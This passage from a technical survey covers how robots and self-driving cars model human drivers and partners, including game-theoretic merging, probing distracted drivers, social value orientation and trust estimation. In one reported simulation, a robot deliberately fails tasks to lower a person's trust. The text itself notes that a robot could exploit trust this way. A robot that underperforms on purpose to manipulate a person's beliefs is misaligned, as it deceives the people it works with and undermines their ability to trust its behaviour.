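A lower β does not describe such a determined driver, who holds speed on purpose, because even a β of zero only makes holding speed as likely as braking. Suppose the planner assigns probability p to having met one and assumes that all other drivers brake. Merging is then worth 1 − 11p to the car, which is positive only if p is below 1/11, or about 9 percent. In the example with following distances, a driver who could commit first would give back nothing, because the car would then take only 1 metre.

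Sadigh accepts that the model would not work well against an adversarial driver but argues that it is good enough for everyday interactions. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (*Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2018) object that the model makes the driver a pure follower, who treats the car's future path as unchangeable and fully accommodates it. The driver would also have to see or exactly predict that path, which they consider hardly realistic except over very short horizons.

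Their alternative divides the planning between two levels. A strategic planner looks five seconds ahead using a simplified picture of the road, which includes only how far one car is ahead of the other, how much faster it is, and where each car is across the lanes. Leaving out most of the physics makes it possible to work through the interaction as a game. The planner works backward from the end of the five seconds in half-second steps. For each situation and each action the car could take, it scores every possible response by the driver, adding the response's immediate reward to the value of the situation it leads to. The noisily rational formula turns those scores into probabilities. The planner then stores the car action with the highest expected value and moves to the previous step.

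The value of a later situation depends on what the car would do there, so the driver in this model can accelerate now to make the car back off later. This is still a leader-follower game because the car moves first within each step, but the car commits to only half a second at a time.

The most detailed version covers a grid of 226,800 situations, which Fisac and colleagues calculated in advance and stored as a lookup table. A tactical planner uses the table while driving. It plans only the next half second, with more realistic vehicle physics, and adds the stored value V of the situation at the end:

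R_R = (reward over the next half second) + V(situation at the end of that half second)

The models differ as follows:

| Model of the person | What the person knows | What the person wants |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect teammate | The best joint plan | The same as the robot |
| Short-sighted teammate | What the robot is doing now | The same as the robot, but only at this moment |
| Best response | The car's plan for the whole horizon | Their own reward |
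| Hierarchical game | The current situation, the car's current action, and how the car would act in later situations | Their own reward, pursued with some noise |

Fisac and colleagues tested the planner in simulation on a two-lane highway. In one scenario, the car started behind the human driver in the right lane and had to merge ahead of them. With the tactical planner alone, the car drove past but never merged. With both levels, it merged. In another scenario, the car started behind the driver in the same lane. With the tactical planner alone, it accelerated, then braked and stayed behind. With a hierarchical planner, it overtook, reaching 39.94 metres per second, 4.94 above its target speed.

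Fisac and colleagues tested whether the strategic planner helped simply because it looked further ahead. They extended the tactical planner's horizon to two seconds and started its search from several different plans. It still failed to overtake and was now too slow for real-time use. They then tried it behind a driver who kept to a constant 24 metres per second. The car braked abruptly to avoid a collision and stayed behind, because every time the planner replanned, it predicted that the driver would accelerate as hard as possible over the next second.

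Most of these tests left out the term du_H*/du_R, so the tactical planner looked for an equilibrium without relying on the driver's response. When Fisac and colleagues put the term back, both hierarchical planners tried to merge before they had passed the human driver, and caused a collision. This is consistent with the following-distance example, where the leader takes much more space than the equilibrium allows. But these planners combined the 2016 method with the new strategic values, so we can't conclude from the crash that the original planner would have caused one. In some other situations the term made no difference. Because it also takes a lot of computation, Fisac and colleagues recommend leaving it out for the manoeuvres they studied.

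The strategic planner's behaviour also depended on β, which set how predictable it assumed the driver to be. The car overtook when β was 1 but stayed behind when β was below 0.3, because an unpredictable driver made a collision too likely.

The evidence for the hierarchical planner comes entirely from simulated drivers. Most of them planned over a short horizon and predicted the car's next half second accurately. The tests show what can happen when a planner is wrong about what the driver knows. They don't show how often real drivers try to influence a car or how well the strategic planner would predict them. The method also handles only two vehicles, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles.

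A planner that accounts for the driver's influence does not necessarily drive more considerately. In the overtaking scenario, the most detailed version first drove up close behind the human driver because it predicted they would move over, and changed lanes itself only if they did not. Its reward favoured being ahead and set a target speed slightly above the driver's. Fisac and colleagues argue that how aggressively the car drives depends on the reward the designer chooses, which could, for example, penalise forcing other drivers into abrupt manoeuvres.

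## How can a robot learn the internal state of the person in front of it?

Sadigh's planner gave every driver the same reward weights. Real drivers differ, and this matters most when a driver is looking at a phone and may not respond to a merge at all. Sensors can measure a car's speed and position, but a robot has to infer attention, driving style or trust from what people do.

### Updating a belief from one reaction

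Suppose a car wants to merge ahead of a driver and first nudges towards their lane. The planner starts with a 20 percent belief that the driver is distracted. A distracted driver has a 90 percent chance of not slowing when the car nudges in, and an attentive driver has a 10 percent chance. Bayes' rule, which also underlies the belief update in inverse reinforcement learning, gives

P(distracted | did not slow) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

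P(distracted | slowed) = (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 0.03

The belief that the driver is distracted rises only to 69 percent because attentive drivers, though they rarely fail to slow, are four times as common as distracted ones. If the driver ignores a second nudge, it rises to about 95 percent. This second update assumes that an attentive driver's two reactions are independent. But an attentive driver who has decided not to give way would ignore both nudges, and a planner that considers only these two internal states would classify that driver as distracted.

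The update can change what the car should do. Suppose the rewards are the same as in the merging example, attentive drivers always brake for a full merge, and distracted drivers never do. Merging is then better than waiting only if the car's estimated probability that the driver is distracted is below about 9 percent, the same threshold as for a determined driver. At 20 percent, the car waits and gets a reward of 0. If it nudges first and merges only when the driver slows, its average reward is 0.52 per encounter, so the nudge is worthwhile if making it reduces the reward by less than that. In 2 percent of encounters, the car still merges into a collision because a distracted driver happened to slow after the nudge.

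Most estimation is passive, meaning the robot updates its belief from whatever it happens to observe. If the car stays in its lane, attentive and distracted drivers may both keep their speed. The observation is then equally likely for either kind of driver, so the belief stays at 20 percent however long the car watches.

### Acting while the belief is uncertain

Even a passive robot has to choose its movements before it knows what someone intends. It could act as if the most probable internal state were the true one. In *Intention-Aware Motion Planning*, Bandyopadhyay, Won and colleagues compared this rule with a planner that uses the whole belief. In their simulations, a robot vehicle meets a pedestrian walking to one of several places, some of them across the road. The hidden state is the pedestrian's goal.

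They treat the encounter as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which each action changes the situation and produces an observation, but part of the situation stays hidden. The solution is a rule that assigns an action to every possible belief about the situation. Large POMDPs are too hard to solve exactly, so they assume that the vehicle can see everything except the person's goal. The planner then needs a belief over only a few possible goals, and an approximate method can find a good rule.

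The two planners behave differently at a zebra crossing, where the pedestrian's paths to two goals overlap for the first five seconds and the belief is still nearly even at the end of that time. If walking straight on is slightly more probable than crossing, the first planner keeps its speed. When the pedestrian turns onto the crossing a second later, the vehicle can neither stop in time nor get past. The planner that uses the whole belief accelerates at five seconds, so the vehicle passes the pedestrian before either path becomes dangerous.

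The table gives accident rates for two other settings, each based on 4,500 simulated encounters. An accident means the vehicle came within a set distance of the pedestrian.

| Setting | Randomness in the pedestrian's movement | Acts on the most probable goal | Uses the whole belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open lane | none | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Open lane | high | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Narrow lane with walkways | none | 1.6% | 0.07% |
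| Narrow lane with walkways | high | 4.0% | 3.2% |

Most of the advantage disappears when pedestrians move erratically, because their movements then reveal little about their goals. In the last row, the planner with fewer accidents also took longer (21.9 seconds on average, against 18.4), so some of its safety may come from greater caution.

The team also tested the method on a robot golf cart in a car park with three pedestrians. Two seconds into the run, the belief suggested that nobody would cross. The planner kept the speed low anyway, because the chance of a crossing was still substantial and the penalty for an accident was high. Three seconds later, one pedestrian was crossing.

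In another simulation, the hidden state was the style of a driver approaching an intersection without traffic lights. The driver could be distracted, oblivious to other cars, impatient or opportunistic. An impatient driver never stops and speeds up when the robot slows down, whereas an opportunistic driver behaves similarly but stops to avoid a collision. The planner that had to infer the style did almost as well as planners that knew it in advance. Planners that assumed the wrong style usually did poorly. However, every simulated driver had one of the four styles in the planner's model, so the test did not cover drivers who fit none of them.

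In *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* (2017), Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer used simulated freeway driving to measure how much a self-driving car gains by inferring other drivers' internal states. They compared a baseline planner that treated all drivers as identical with one that was given every driver's true internal state, which set the upper limit on performance. Planners that kept a probability estimate of each driver's internal state closed most of the gap between the two, especially when the hidden traits were correlated with something the car could measure.

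### Probing a driver to learn more

The complete solution of a POMDP would include a nudge whenever the information was worth its cost. But a car's steering and acceleration vary continuously, which makes that solution too hard to compute. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, instead reward the car directly for learning about the driver. They measure the planner's uncertainty by the entropy of its belief:

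H(b) = −(sum over θ_H of b(θ_H) × log b(θ_H))

Entropy is zero if the planner is certain and highest if all internal states are equally probable. With logarithms to base 2, a 20 percent belief that the driver is distracted has an entropy of 0.72 bits. If the driver slows after the nudge, entropy falls to 0.18 bits. If the driver does not slow, it rises to 0.89 bits, because the belief in distraction rises to 69 percent, which is closer to even odds than 20 percent. The average, weighted by how likely each reaction is, is 0.36 bits, so the planner can expect the nudge to halve its uncertainty.

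The car's reward at each step is the reduction in entropy plus its ordinary driving reward:

r_R = H(b_t) − H(b_{t+1}) + λ × r_goal

The term r_goal keeps the car from colliding with a driver while it probes them, and λ sets the term's weight. The team chose λ by experiment. To score a plan, the planner computes the best responses of an attentive driver and a distracted driver, and it favours plans for which the two differ clearly. The search uses the derivative du_H*/du_R from the best-response planner, calculated for each internal state and averaged over the car's belief about which state the driver is in.

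The planner produced information-gathering actions in three scenarios:

- On a highway, the car nudged into the neighbouring driver's lane. An attentive driver slows down or speeds up to avoid it, while a distracted driver may keep their speed.
- With the driver behind it in the same lane, the car braked. An attentive driver also slows down, while a distracted driver gets closer.
- At an intersection, the car inched forward. An attentive driver slows down, while a distracted driver does not.

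Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in the team's simulator. In half the conditions, the team told them to watch the road and avoid collisions, and in the other half they played a game on a mobile phone. The team compared the probing car with a passive one that only avoided collisions and updated its belief from its observations.

Averaged across the probing car and the passive car, the planners assigned a probability of 0.66 to "attentive" when people were watching the road and 0.34 when they were playing the game. The probing car distinguished the two states significantly better, giving attentive drivers a higher probability of being attentive and distracted drivers a lower one than the passive car did (F = 1444.8 for the interaction). In simulation, the passive car sometimes classified drivers wrongly. The tests use many measurements from a few people, as in the group's study of influence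 on drivers.

The probing car also adjusted to what it learned. With distracted drivers it returned to its own lane, braked less, or stopped at the intersection and backed up. But it had to start the probe before it knew whether the driver was paying attention, and braking in front of someone is most dangerous if that person is looking at a phone.

The model of a distracted driver is crude. The team learned a reward function from ordinary driving and then manually lowered the weights on avoiding collisions. This describes someone who cares less about crashing, not someone who hasn't seen the car. The best-response calculation even assumes that the driver knows the car's plan. The model may still predict that the driver won't slow down, which is enough to distinguish distracted drivers from attentive ones, but it could be badly wrong about what a distracted driver does after looking up.

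The planner also assumes that the person's internal state stays the same during the encounter. Sadigh and colleagues point out that probing might change it, for example by making a defensive driver more aggressive. They did not test whether people accept being probed.

### When probing should stop

An entropy reward encourages a robot to gather information even if it is useless. If the car's estimate of the chance that a driver is distracted starts at 1 percent, it rises to only about 8 percent after the driver ignores the nudge. This is still below the 9 percent threshold in the merging example, so the car merges whatever the driver does. The nudge cannot improve the decision, but it still reduces the expected entropy slightly.

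*Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes implicit methods as an alternative to explicit methods like the one above, which add a reward for information. Implicit methods predict how the planner's belief about the person would change along each branch of a plan, so the planner probes only if it expects better knowledge to improve the driving that follows.

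A simulated ramp merge in *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) shows how a planner can act to learn about another driver. The car had to infer whether a driver on the main road was cautious or aggressive. After 0.8 seconds it accelerated, which made its immediate driving worse but forced the driver to react. The driver yielded, and the car's estimate shifted to "cautious".

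Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, keep an explicit reward but make it fade as the planner becomes more certain. They represent the driver's hidden trait by a single number and define clarity as

clarity = 1 / (1 + variance of the estimate)

The planner's penalty is proportional to 1 minus clarity. If the variance falls from 1 to 0.25, clarity rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the penalty falls from 0.5 to 0.2 units. Wang and colleagues prove that, apart from errors in the optimisation, the planner never gives up more of its other rewards to gain information than the current penalty, so it gives up little once clarity is high.

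The car's safety margin also depends on the same estimate. The planner applies this margin to the average of the worst predicted outcomes, and the margin grows with the variance and shrinks as the planner learns. Across 5,000 simulations, the car succeeded in 94.6 percent of merges and collided in 1.2 percent. At intersections, it succeeded in 93.2 percent of runs and collided in 1.4 percent. It performed better than the methods it was compared with.

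The proof assumes that the driver's trait does not change and that the variance correctly reflects how wrong the estimate may be. If either fails, the planner can become confident in a wrong estimate and reduce its safety margin. A driver who picks up a phone halfway through the merge would break the first assumption.

*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) describes a planner that combines probing with influence. The planner keeps one belief over a driver's intentions, such as yielding or merging aggressively, and another over how the driver carries them out, such as braking gradually or suddenly. It probes to reduce the entropy of both beliefs, while a second term in its objective favours behaviour that the designers specified as safe and cooperative. A limit on the worst predicted outcomes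 is meant to keep the probes tolerable to people, but the designers set that limit themselves and tested the method only in simulation.

### Estimating how much a driver cares about others

An attentive driver may still refuse to make room. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, describe this difference with social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how people weigh their own reward against someone else's. They write it as an angle φ:

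utility = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × the other's reward

An egoistic driver has an angle of 0° and counts only their own reward. A prosocial driver, at 45°, weighs both rewards equally, and an altruistic driver, at 90°, counts only the other's. A competitive driver, at −45°, gains when the other loses.

In the merging example, suppose the driver can choose whether to open a gap. If the driver opens it, the driver gets −0.2 and the car gets 1. Otherwise, the driver gets 0.5 and the car gets 0. Opening the gap gives the driver a higher utility if sin(φ) is greater than 0.7 × cos(φ), which is true when φ is above about 35°. A prosocial driver therefore makes room and an egoistic driver does not, although both maximise a utility and dislike braking equally.

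To estimate the angle, the planner predicts a path for each candidate value and compares it with the path the driver takes. It assigns higher probability to angles whose predicted paths match more closely. The predictions come from an equilibrium between the cars, because in many merges it isn't clear who leads and who follows.

Schwarting and colleagues learned the drivers' reward functions from recordings of traffic on US Highway 101 and tested the model on 92 merges from the same dataset. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted positions relative to the simplest model.

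| Prediction model | Error |
|---|---|
| Each driver treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes | 1.000 |
| Drivers respond to each other, and all are egoistic | 0.947 |
| The best fixed angle for each interaction | 0.821 |
| An angle that the model updates during the interaction | 0.753 |

Modelling the drivers' responses to each other reduced the error by only 5 percent, so most of the 25 percent reduction came from the angle. Because these errors are squared, a 25 percent reduction means that the typical distance between predicted and actual positions fell by about 13 percent.

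The angle estimated by the most accurate version is also the hardest to interpret as a driver's personality. In one merge, the second car's estimated angle was egoistic at first, became more prosocial within about three seconds as the car dropped back, and returned to egoistic once the other car had merged. The angle may describe the manoeuvre more than the person. Merging drivers were more competitive than the others (p < 0.002), but this may also reflect the situation, since a driver whose lane is about to end has good reason to push in.

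The estimate also depends on the cars interacting. In a simulated merge where the other driver's true angle was 80°, the estimate was inaccurate while the cars were far apart, converged quickly to the true value once they had to respond to each other, and drifted away afterwards. A car that relies on passive estimation may therefore learn whether a driver is cooperative only when its lane is about to end.

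*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) criticises the need to divide rewards into one's own and the other's. Avoiding a collision benefits both drivers, so a driver who brakes to prevent one might be selfish or considerate. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) estimates the orientation together with the weights of the driver's personal reward, so two drivers can differ both in how much they dislike braking and in how much they care about others.

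### Sorting people into types

Several recent systems sort drivers into a few broad categories instead. *An Intention-driven Lane Change Framework Considering Heterogeneous Dynamic Cooperation in Mixed-traffic Environment* (2025) computes six statistics from each recorded drive, such as average speed and maximum acceleration. An algorithm groups the drives into aggressive, normal and conservative styles, and a classifier then estimates the probability of each style for a car on the road. *TGLD* (2025) uses similar categories and gives each a fixed number in the driver's reward: 0.7 for aggressive, 0.5 for normal and 0.3 for defensive.

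These categories are quick to estimate, but they describe how someone has been driving, which may not predict whether they will make room. A driver who is late for work may drive fast and still let others in. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) updates its estimate of a driver's style during the interaction, when the driver's change of speed conflicts with its prediction. However, it assumes that the style itself never changes.

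The pedestrian classifier by Shi and colleagues halved collisions only in the most cooperative of their simulated crowds, where 10 of the 20 pedestrians were cooperative. The robot collided in 2.8 percent of those runs, against 5.6 percent with the best earlier method. With five cooperative pedestrians, both methods led to collisions in 7.2 percent of runs, and with none, the classifier did slightly worse, at 11.6 percent against 10.0. The robot also spent about twice as much time inside people's safety distance as it did with the earlier method.

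### Trust, which the robot changes as it acts

Most of these methods treat the internal state as fixed during an encounter, but a person's trust in a robot changes each time the robot succeeds or fails. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a planner that estimates this trust and accounts for how it changes.

In their task, a robot arm clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. When it reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and take the object themselves. The person and the robot share the reward:

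| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model represents trust as a number from 1 to 7. After each object it predicts

new trust = a × old trust + b + noise

where a and b depend on what just happened, such as a success with a bottle or a failure with the glass. Trust then determines q, the chance of success that the person expects, and the person lets the robot continue with probability

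P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q × reward for success + (1 − q) × reward for failure)))

This is the noisily rational formula with β set to 1. Someone who expects the robot to succeed 70 percent of the time would let it take a bottle with probability 0.67, but the glass with probability only 0.35. If they expect it to succeed 90 percent of the time, the probability for the glass rises to 0.86.

The team fitted the model to data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online and rated their trust after each object. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell more when it had been higher. The model predicted people's choices only slightly better than one without trust (log-likelihood of −153.37 against −156.40), even though it had more parameters to fit.

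A planner that uses this model starts with the bottles and leaves the glass until last, when people are more likely to trust the robot. A planner that ignores trust starts with the glass because it is worth the most. Chen and colleagues compared the two planners with 201 people online and 20 people working beside a real robot, which always succeeded. The trust-aware planner earned significantly more reward in both studies, and people stepped in to take the glass 31 percent less often online and 71 percent less often with the real robot.

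It isn't clear how much of this gain came from estimating people's trust. The change in average trust did not differ significantly between the two planners, and the studies did not test a robot that followed a fixed rule of handling the safest objects first, which might have done as well.

Estimating trust matters more when the robot is unreliable. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that would drop the glass 90 percent of the time, so the person ought to step in, and they allowed it to fail on purpose. The planner had the robot reach for the can first to gauge the person's trust. If the simulated person let it continue, the planner inferred that trust was high, and the robot deliberately failed with the bottles so that the person would take the glass. If the person stepped in, trust was already low and deliberate failure was unnecessary. This policy averaged −1.36 over 10,000 simulated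 runs, compared with −1.65 for one that tried to maximise trust.

The team did not test deliberate failure with real people. The model assumes people do not expect a robot to deceive them, and someone who noticed that the failures were intentional might respond differently. Lowering trust helps the person here because the person and the robot share a reward, but a robot with a separate reward could use the same model to exploit the person's trust.

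Later work tracks more than one hidden state. The planner in *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) helps the person and the robot form accurate beliefs about each other's intentions and capabilities. In the paper's experiments, this raised both team performance and trust. The approach addresses one of the limits Chen and colleagues acknowledge, which is that a single number cannot represent someone who trusts a robot with bottles but not with glass.

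## What goes wrong when people are not rational in the way the robot assumes?

Even with an accurate model of a driver's style, a planner can mispredict the driver if its rule for how preferences lead to actions is wrong. The noisily rational model allows for random slips, which are independent of one another and become rarer as their consequences get worse. But many human errors are systematic, meaning that people repeatedly err in the same direction or in the same situation.

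### Errors that do not depend on the stakes

In the merging example, the car should merge only if fewer than 1 in 11 drivers fail to brake. With β at 1, the noisily rational model predicts that about 1 in 18,000 will fail to brake. If 1 in 10 drivers is looking at a phone and does not react, the average reward for merging is −0.1, so the car should wait. Its planner, however, calculated an expected reward of 0.999 for merging.

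An engineer could lower β until the model also predicts that 1 driver in 10 fails to brake, which happens at a β of about 0.224. The car then waits, as it should. But this value fits only that situation, because the model ties the error rate to the penalty for the error, and inattention does not follow that rule. If the penalty for a crash is 50 instead of 10, the model with the same β predicts that only 1 driver in 70,000 will fail to brake, although drivers looking at their phones fail to notice the car just as often as before. In a gentle merge, where the penalty for holding speed is only 1, it predicts that 46 percent of drivers will not brake, although nine in ten are watching the road.

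### How people choose under risk

People also deviate from the model when they can see everything that matters but don't know how things will turn out. Offered either $100 for certain or an 80 percent chance of $130, they tend to take the $100, although the gamble is worth $104 on average. The noisily rational model cannot predict this, because no value of β makes a person more likely to choose the worse of two options than the better one.

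Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, give the robot a risk-aware model based on cumulative prospect theory, a description of choice under risk from behavioural economics. The theory distorts both the rewards and the probabilities. In slightly different letters, the perceived value of a reward is

v(R) = R^a if R is zero or positive

v(R) = −λ × (−R)^b if R is negative

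With a and b between 0 and 1, the difference between two large amounts feels smaller than the same difference between two small ones. If λ is above 1, losses count for more than gains of the same size. The perceived weight of a probability is

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

When g is below 1, small probabilities feel larger than they are and large ones feel smaller. Gains and losses each have their own g. If an action has several possible gains or losses, the theory applies w to the chance of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, and takes the differences. Kwon and colleagues then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 and calculate the perceived reward of each action:

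R_CPT(u_H) = sum over outcomes of (weight × v(R))

This perceived reward replaces R_H in the noisily rational formula, so the modelled person still chooses in a noisily rational way, but based on a distorted view of the possible outcomes.

Suppose a driver approaches a yellow light, using invented numbers. Running a red light costs $500, and stopping makes the driver late, which costs $30. If the light turns red in 5 percent of cases, accelerating costs $25 on average, so a rational driver accelerates. But with b at 0.9 and g at 0.7, the 5 percent chance feels like about 11 percent. The perceived loss is about 30 for accelerating and 21 for stopping, each multiplied by λ, so the risk-aware model predicts that the driver will probably stop.

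### The traffic-light study

Kwon and colleagues gave 30 people online a choice like this. Participants imagined that they were returning a rental car and chose between stopping at a yellow light, which meant a late fee, and accelerating, which risked a $500 ticket. The light turned red in either 95 or 5 percent of cases. Some questions gave no probability, some stated it outright, and some described what had happened to earlier drivers, such as the light turning red for 19 of 380 cars. Participants had either eight seconds or unlimited time.

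Most people stopped in every condition, which was the better choice when the light usually turned red and the worse one when it rarely did. The team measured each model's fit by the logarithm of the KL divergence, which reflects how far the predicted shares are from the observed ones, so lower scores are better. The risk-aware model scored −5.7 on average and the noisily rational model −3.3. The risk-aware model's entire advantage came from the 5 percent condition, and the two models did about equally well in the other.

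This comparison gives an advantage to the risk-aware model, which has five extra parameters. Each condition produced only one number to match, the share of people who stopped, and Kwon and colleagues appear to have tested the models on the same choices they used to fit them. They acknowledge that their model could overfit if data are scarce. Still, no value of β could have made the noisily rational model predict that most people would stop in the 5 percent condition.

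The error was also a cautious one, since a car that expected these drivers to accelerate would lose time waiting to turn left across their path but would not cause a crash. The dangerous case is a driver who runs a light that is very likely to turn red. Kwon and colleagues showed that their model can represent such drivers, but they had to use simulated ones.

When one option was clearly better, participants chose it in 93 percent of trials, so risk-aware prediction matters mainly when the options are close in value. In the merging example, the values are far apart, since the driver's penalty is 0.2 for braking and 10 for a collision. Correcting for attitudes to risk would change little there, and the distracted drivers would remain the main problem.

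Cumulative prospect theory has some support from real driving. *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2019) applied it to recorded merges at a roundabout. The resulting model predicted drivers better than a rule based on time to collision, and about as well as a neural network that needed much more training data. Other theories of driving don't assume that drivers maximise anything. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes one of these, risk allostasis theory, which holds that drivers keep adjusting their behaviour to stay at a level of risk that feels right to them. It reports that models built on this theory match natural driving more closely than algorithms that maximise efficiency.

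### A robot that expects caution

A better prediction helps only if the robot can use it. Kwon and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that built towers of cups with a person. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80 percent of the time, so it averaged 21 points. In an online survey of 50 people, a large majority preferred the stable tower. The risk-aware model scored −8.7 on these choices and the noisily rational model scored −1.3.

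Ten people then worked with the real robot. After ten practice rounds, each built one tower with the robot using the risk-aware model and one with it using the noisily rational model. They chose the stable tower in 75 percent of trials. The noisily rational model predicted they would choose the unstable tower, so the robot often reached for the cup the person wanted and had to plan again. With the risk-aware model, people finished significantly faster and the robot's arm travelled a shorter distance. People also rated the work as more efficient, though their preference for the risk-aware robot was not quite statistically significant.

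These people may not have been irrational. The unstable tower was worth only one point more on average, and anyone who slightly disliked seeing a tower collapse had a good reason to avoid it. To predict which cup someone will take, the robot does not need to know whether the cause is a bias or a preference missing from the reward function. A robot that simply assumed people would build the stable tower might have done just as well. The cause matters when the robot has to plan for a different task, because a general bias would affect how people respond to other risks, but a dislike of collapsing towers would not.

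### Counting the same option more than once

Adding similar paths on one side of an obstacle lowers the predicted chance that a person will take the other side. The same fault can change the decision in the merging example. With β at 0.2, the predicted chance of braking is 0.88 and the car waits. If an engineer lists gentle braking and firm braking as separate options, each worth −0.2 to the driver, the combined chance of braking rises to 0.93 and merging becomes worth 0.28 to the car. The car now merges, although nothing about the driver or the road has changed.

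The correction by Bobu and colleagues, which they call LESS, divides the weight of each option by its total similarity to all the available options, including itself:

P(option) ∝ exp(R(option)) / (sum of its similarity to every option)

If similarity is 1 for near-copies and 0 for options with nothing in common, gentle and firm braking each have a total similarity of 2, so each counts for half. The chance of braking then returns to 0.88. For continuous paths, similarity falls gradually as the paths differ more in measurable features, such as distance from an obstacle.

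Bobu and colleagues tested the idea with 77 people online. One group chose between a path to the left of an obstacle and an equally long path to the right, and 47.5 percent went left. The other group had two more paths on the right, and 41 percent went left. Based on the first group's choices, the noisily rational model predicted that 23 percent of the second group would go left, which was significantly different from the actual share. LESS predicted 47.5 percent, which was not significantly different. However, the second group had only 37 people, and the data are also consistent with the extra paths having a moderate effect. People also favoured one of the three paths on the right, which neither model predicted.

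Duplicates also affect what a robot learns from a demonstration. The noisily rational formula gives a low probability to a demonstrated path that resembles many other good paths, so the robot learns too little from it, and it learns too much from a path with few neighbours. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug in tasks such as keeping the mug away from a laptop. A computer cannot compare a demonstration with every possible path, so it draws a sample of them. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent estimates across samples of up to 100 paths, but the difference disappeared with 300 or more. When the team pooled all 12 demonstrations, LESS was less consistent than the standard model. The comparison could not show which model's estimates were more accurate, because nobody knew the participants' true reward functions.

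### Treating a habit as a series of accidents

The noisily rational model cannot learn from repetition, as *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) shows with the example of a person who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the robot knows that the person just wants a short walk, the model still predicts route B on the fifth day as confidently as on the first, because it treats each choice of route A as a separate random error.

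The difference matters for a car that meets the same driver more than once, as it might in slow traffic. Suppose that 1 merge in 10 meets a driver who doesn't brake. The errors could be independent, so that every driver fails one time in ten. Or a tenth of drivers could fail nine times in ten, while the others fail about once in 90 merges. Both assumptions give the same prediction for the first merge, but not for the second:

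| What the driver did the first time | Chance of failing to brake next time, if errors are independent | Chance if some drivers fail habitually |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to brake | 10% | 81% |
| Braked | 10% | 2% |

If errors are independent, the car never merges, because the error rate of 10 percent is above the break-even rate of 9 percent. If errors are habitual, the car can safely merge in front of a driver who braked the first time, and it should certainly wait for one who did not.

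Laidlaw and Dragan build such consistency into the model by assigning probabilities to whole policies instead of single paths. A policy, written π, is a rule that fixes how a person acts in every situation. Its probability depends on J(π), the total reward that someone who followed it could expect:

P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

Each observed action makes the policies that agree with it more probable, and the planner averages the policies' predictions for the next action. This is like inferring a driving style, except that the engineer does not have to list the styles in advance.

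There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network to produce them. It takes in the current situation and a set of random numbers, and each set gives a different policy. The training favours high-reward policies but keeps them diverse. This step needs no human data if the reward function is known. A second network learns from thousands of simulated episodes to predict the next action from the earlier ones.

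On recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together, the noisily rational model predicted players' actions no better than random guessing in all three kitchen layouts. The policy model did nearly as well as a network trained to imitate human players, even though it adapted to each person within a single game of less than three minutes. When people repeatedly made the same inefficient move in the same spot, the noisily rational model kept failing to predict it, but the policy model soon learned to.

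Agents using the model were also better teammates than those using the noisily rational one, but Laidlaw and Dragan tested this only with a simulated partner that imitated human players. A version that remembered its partner's earlier actions did no better than one without memory, so the gain may have come from training with a wide variety of partners rather than from adapting to each one. The method also requires a known reward function, which is much clearer in a cooking game than on a road.

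### When the robot infers the wrong preferences

A wrong model of behaviour also distorts what a robot learns about people's preferences. Suppose a planner uses data on how drivers react to merges to estimate how much they want to avoid a collision. It is given that braking has a reward of −0.2 for them, and it assumes a β of 1. If 1 driver in 10 fails to brake because of a phone, the planner fits a reward that would make failing that common. Under its model, the reward for braking must be higher than the reward for holding speed by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The planner therefore estimates these drivers' reward for a collision at −2.4, when the true value is −10, because it treats inattention as indifference to crashing.

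Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, a robot can badly misjudge a person's preferences even when its model of their behaviour is almost exactly right. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person who behaves almost identically to the model in every situation, but whose reward parameters the robot estimates with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The proof relies on a person who departs from the model only at the exact actions the robot happened to observe, which a real person is unlikely to do.

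Hong and colleagues therefore add a condition on how behaviour depends on preferences. Roughly, making an option more rewarding must never make a person less likely to choose it: someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla does not switch to vanilla when the chocolate improves. Under this condition,

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

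where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the model's error halves the limit on the reward error, so improving the model is worthwhile even if it never becomes perfect. But if c is very small, the limit is too loose to be useful, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

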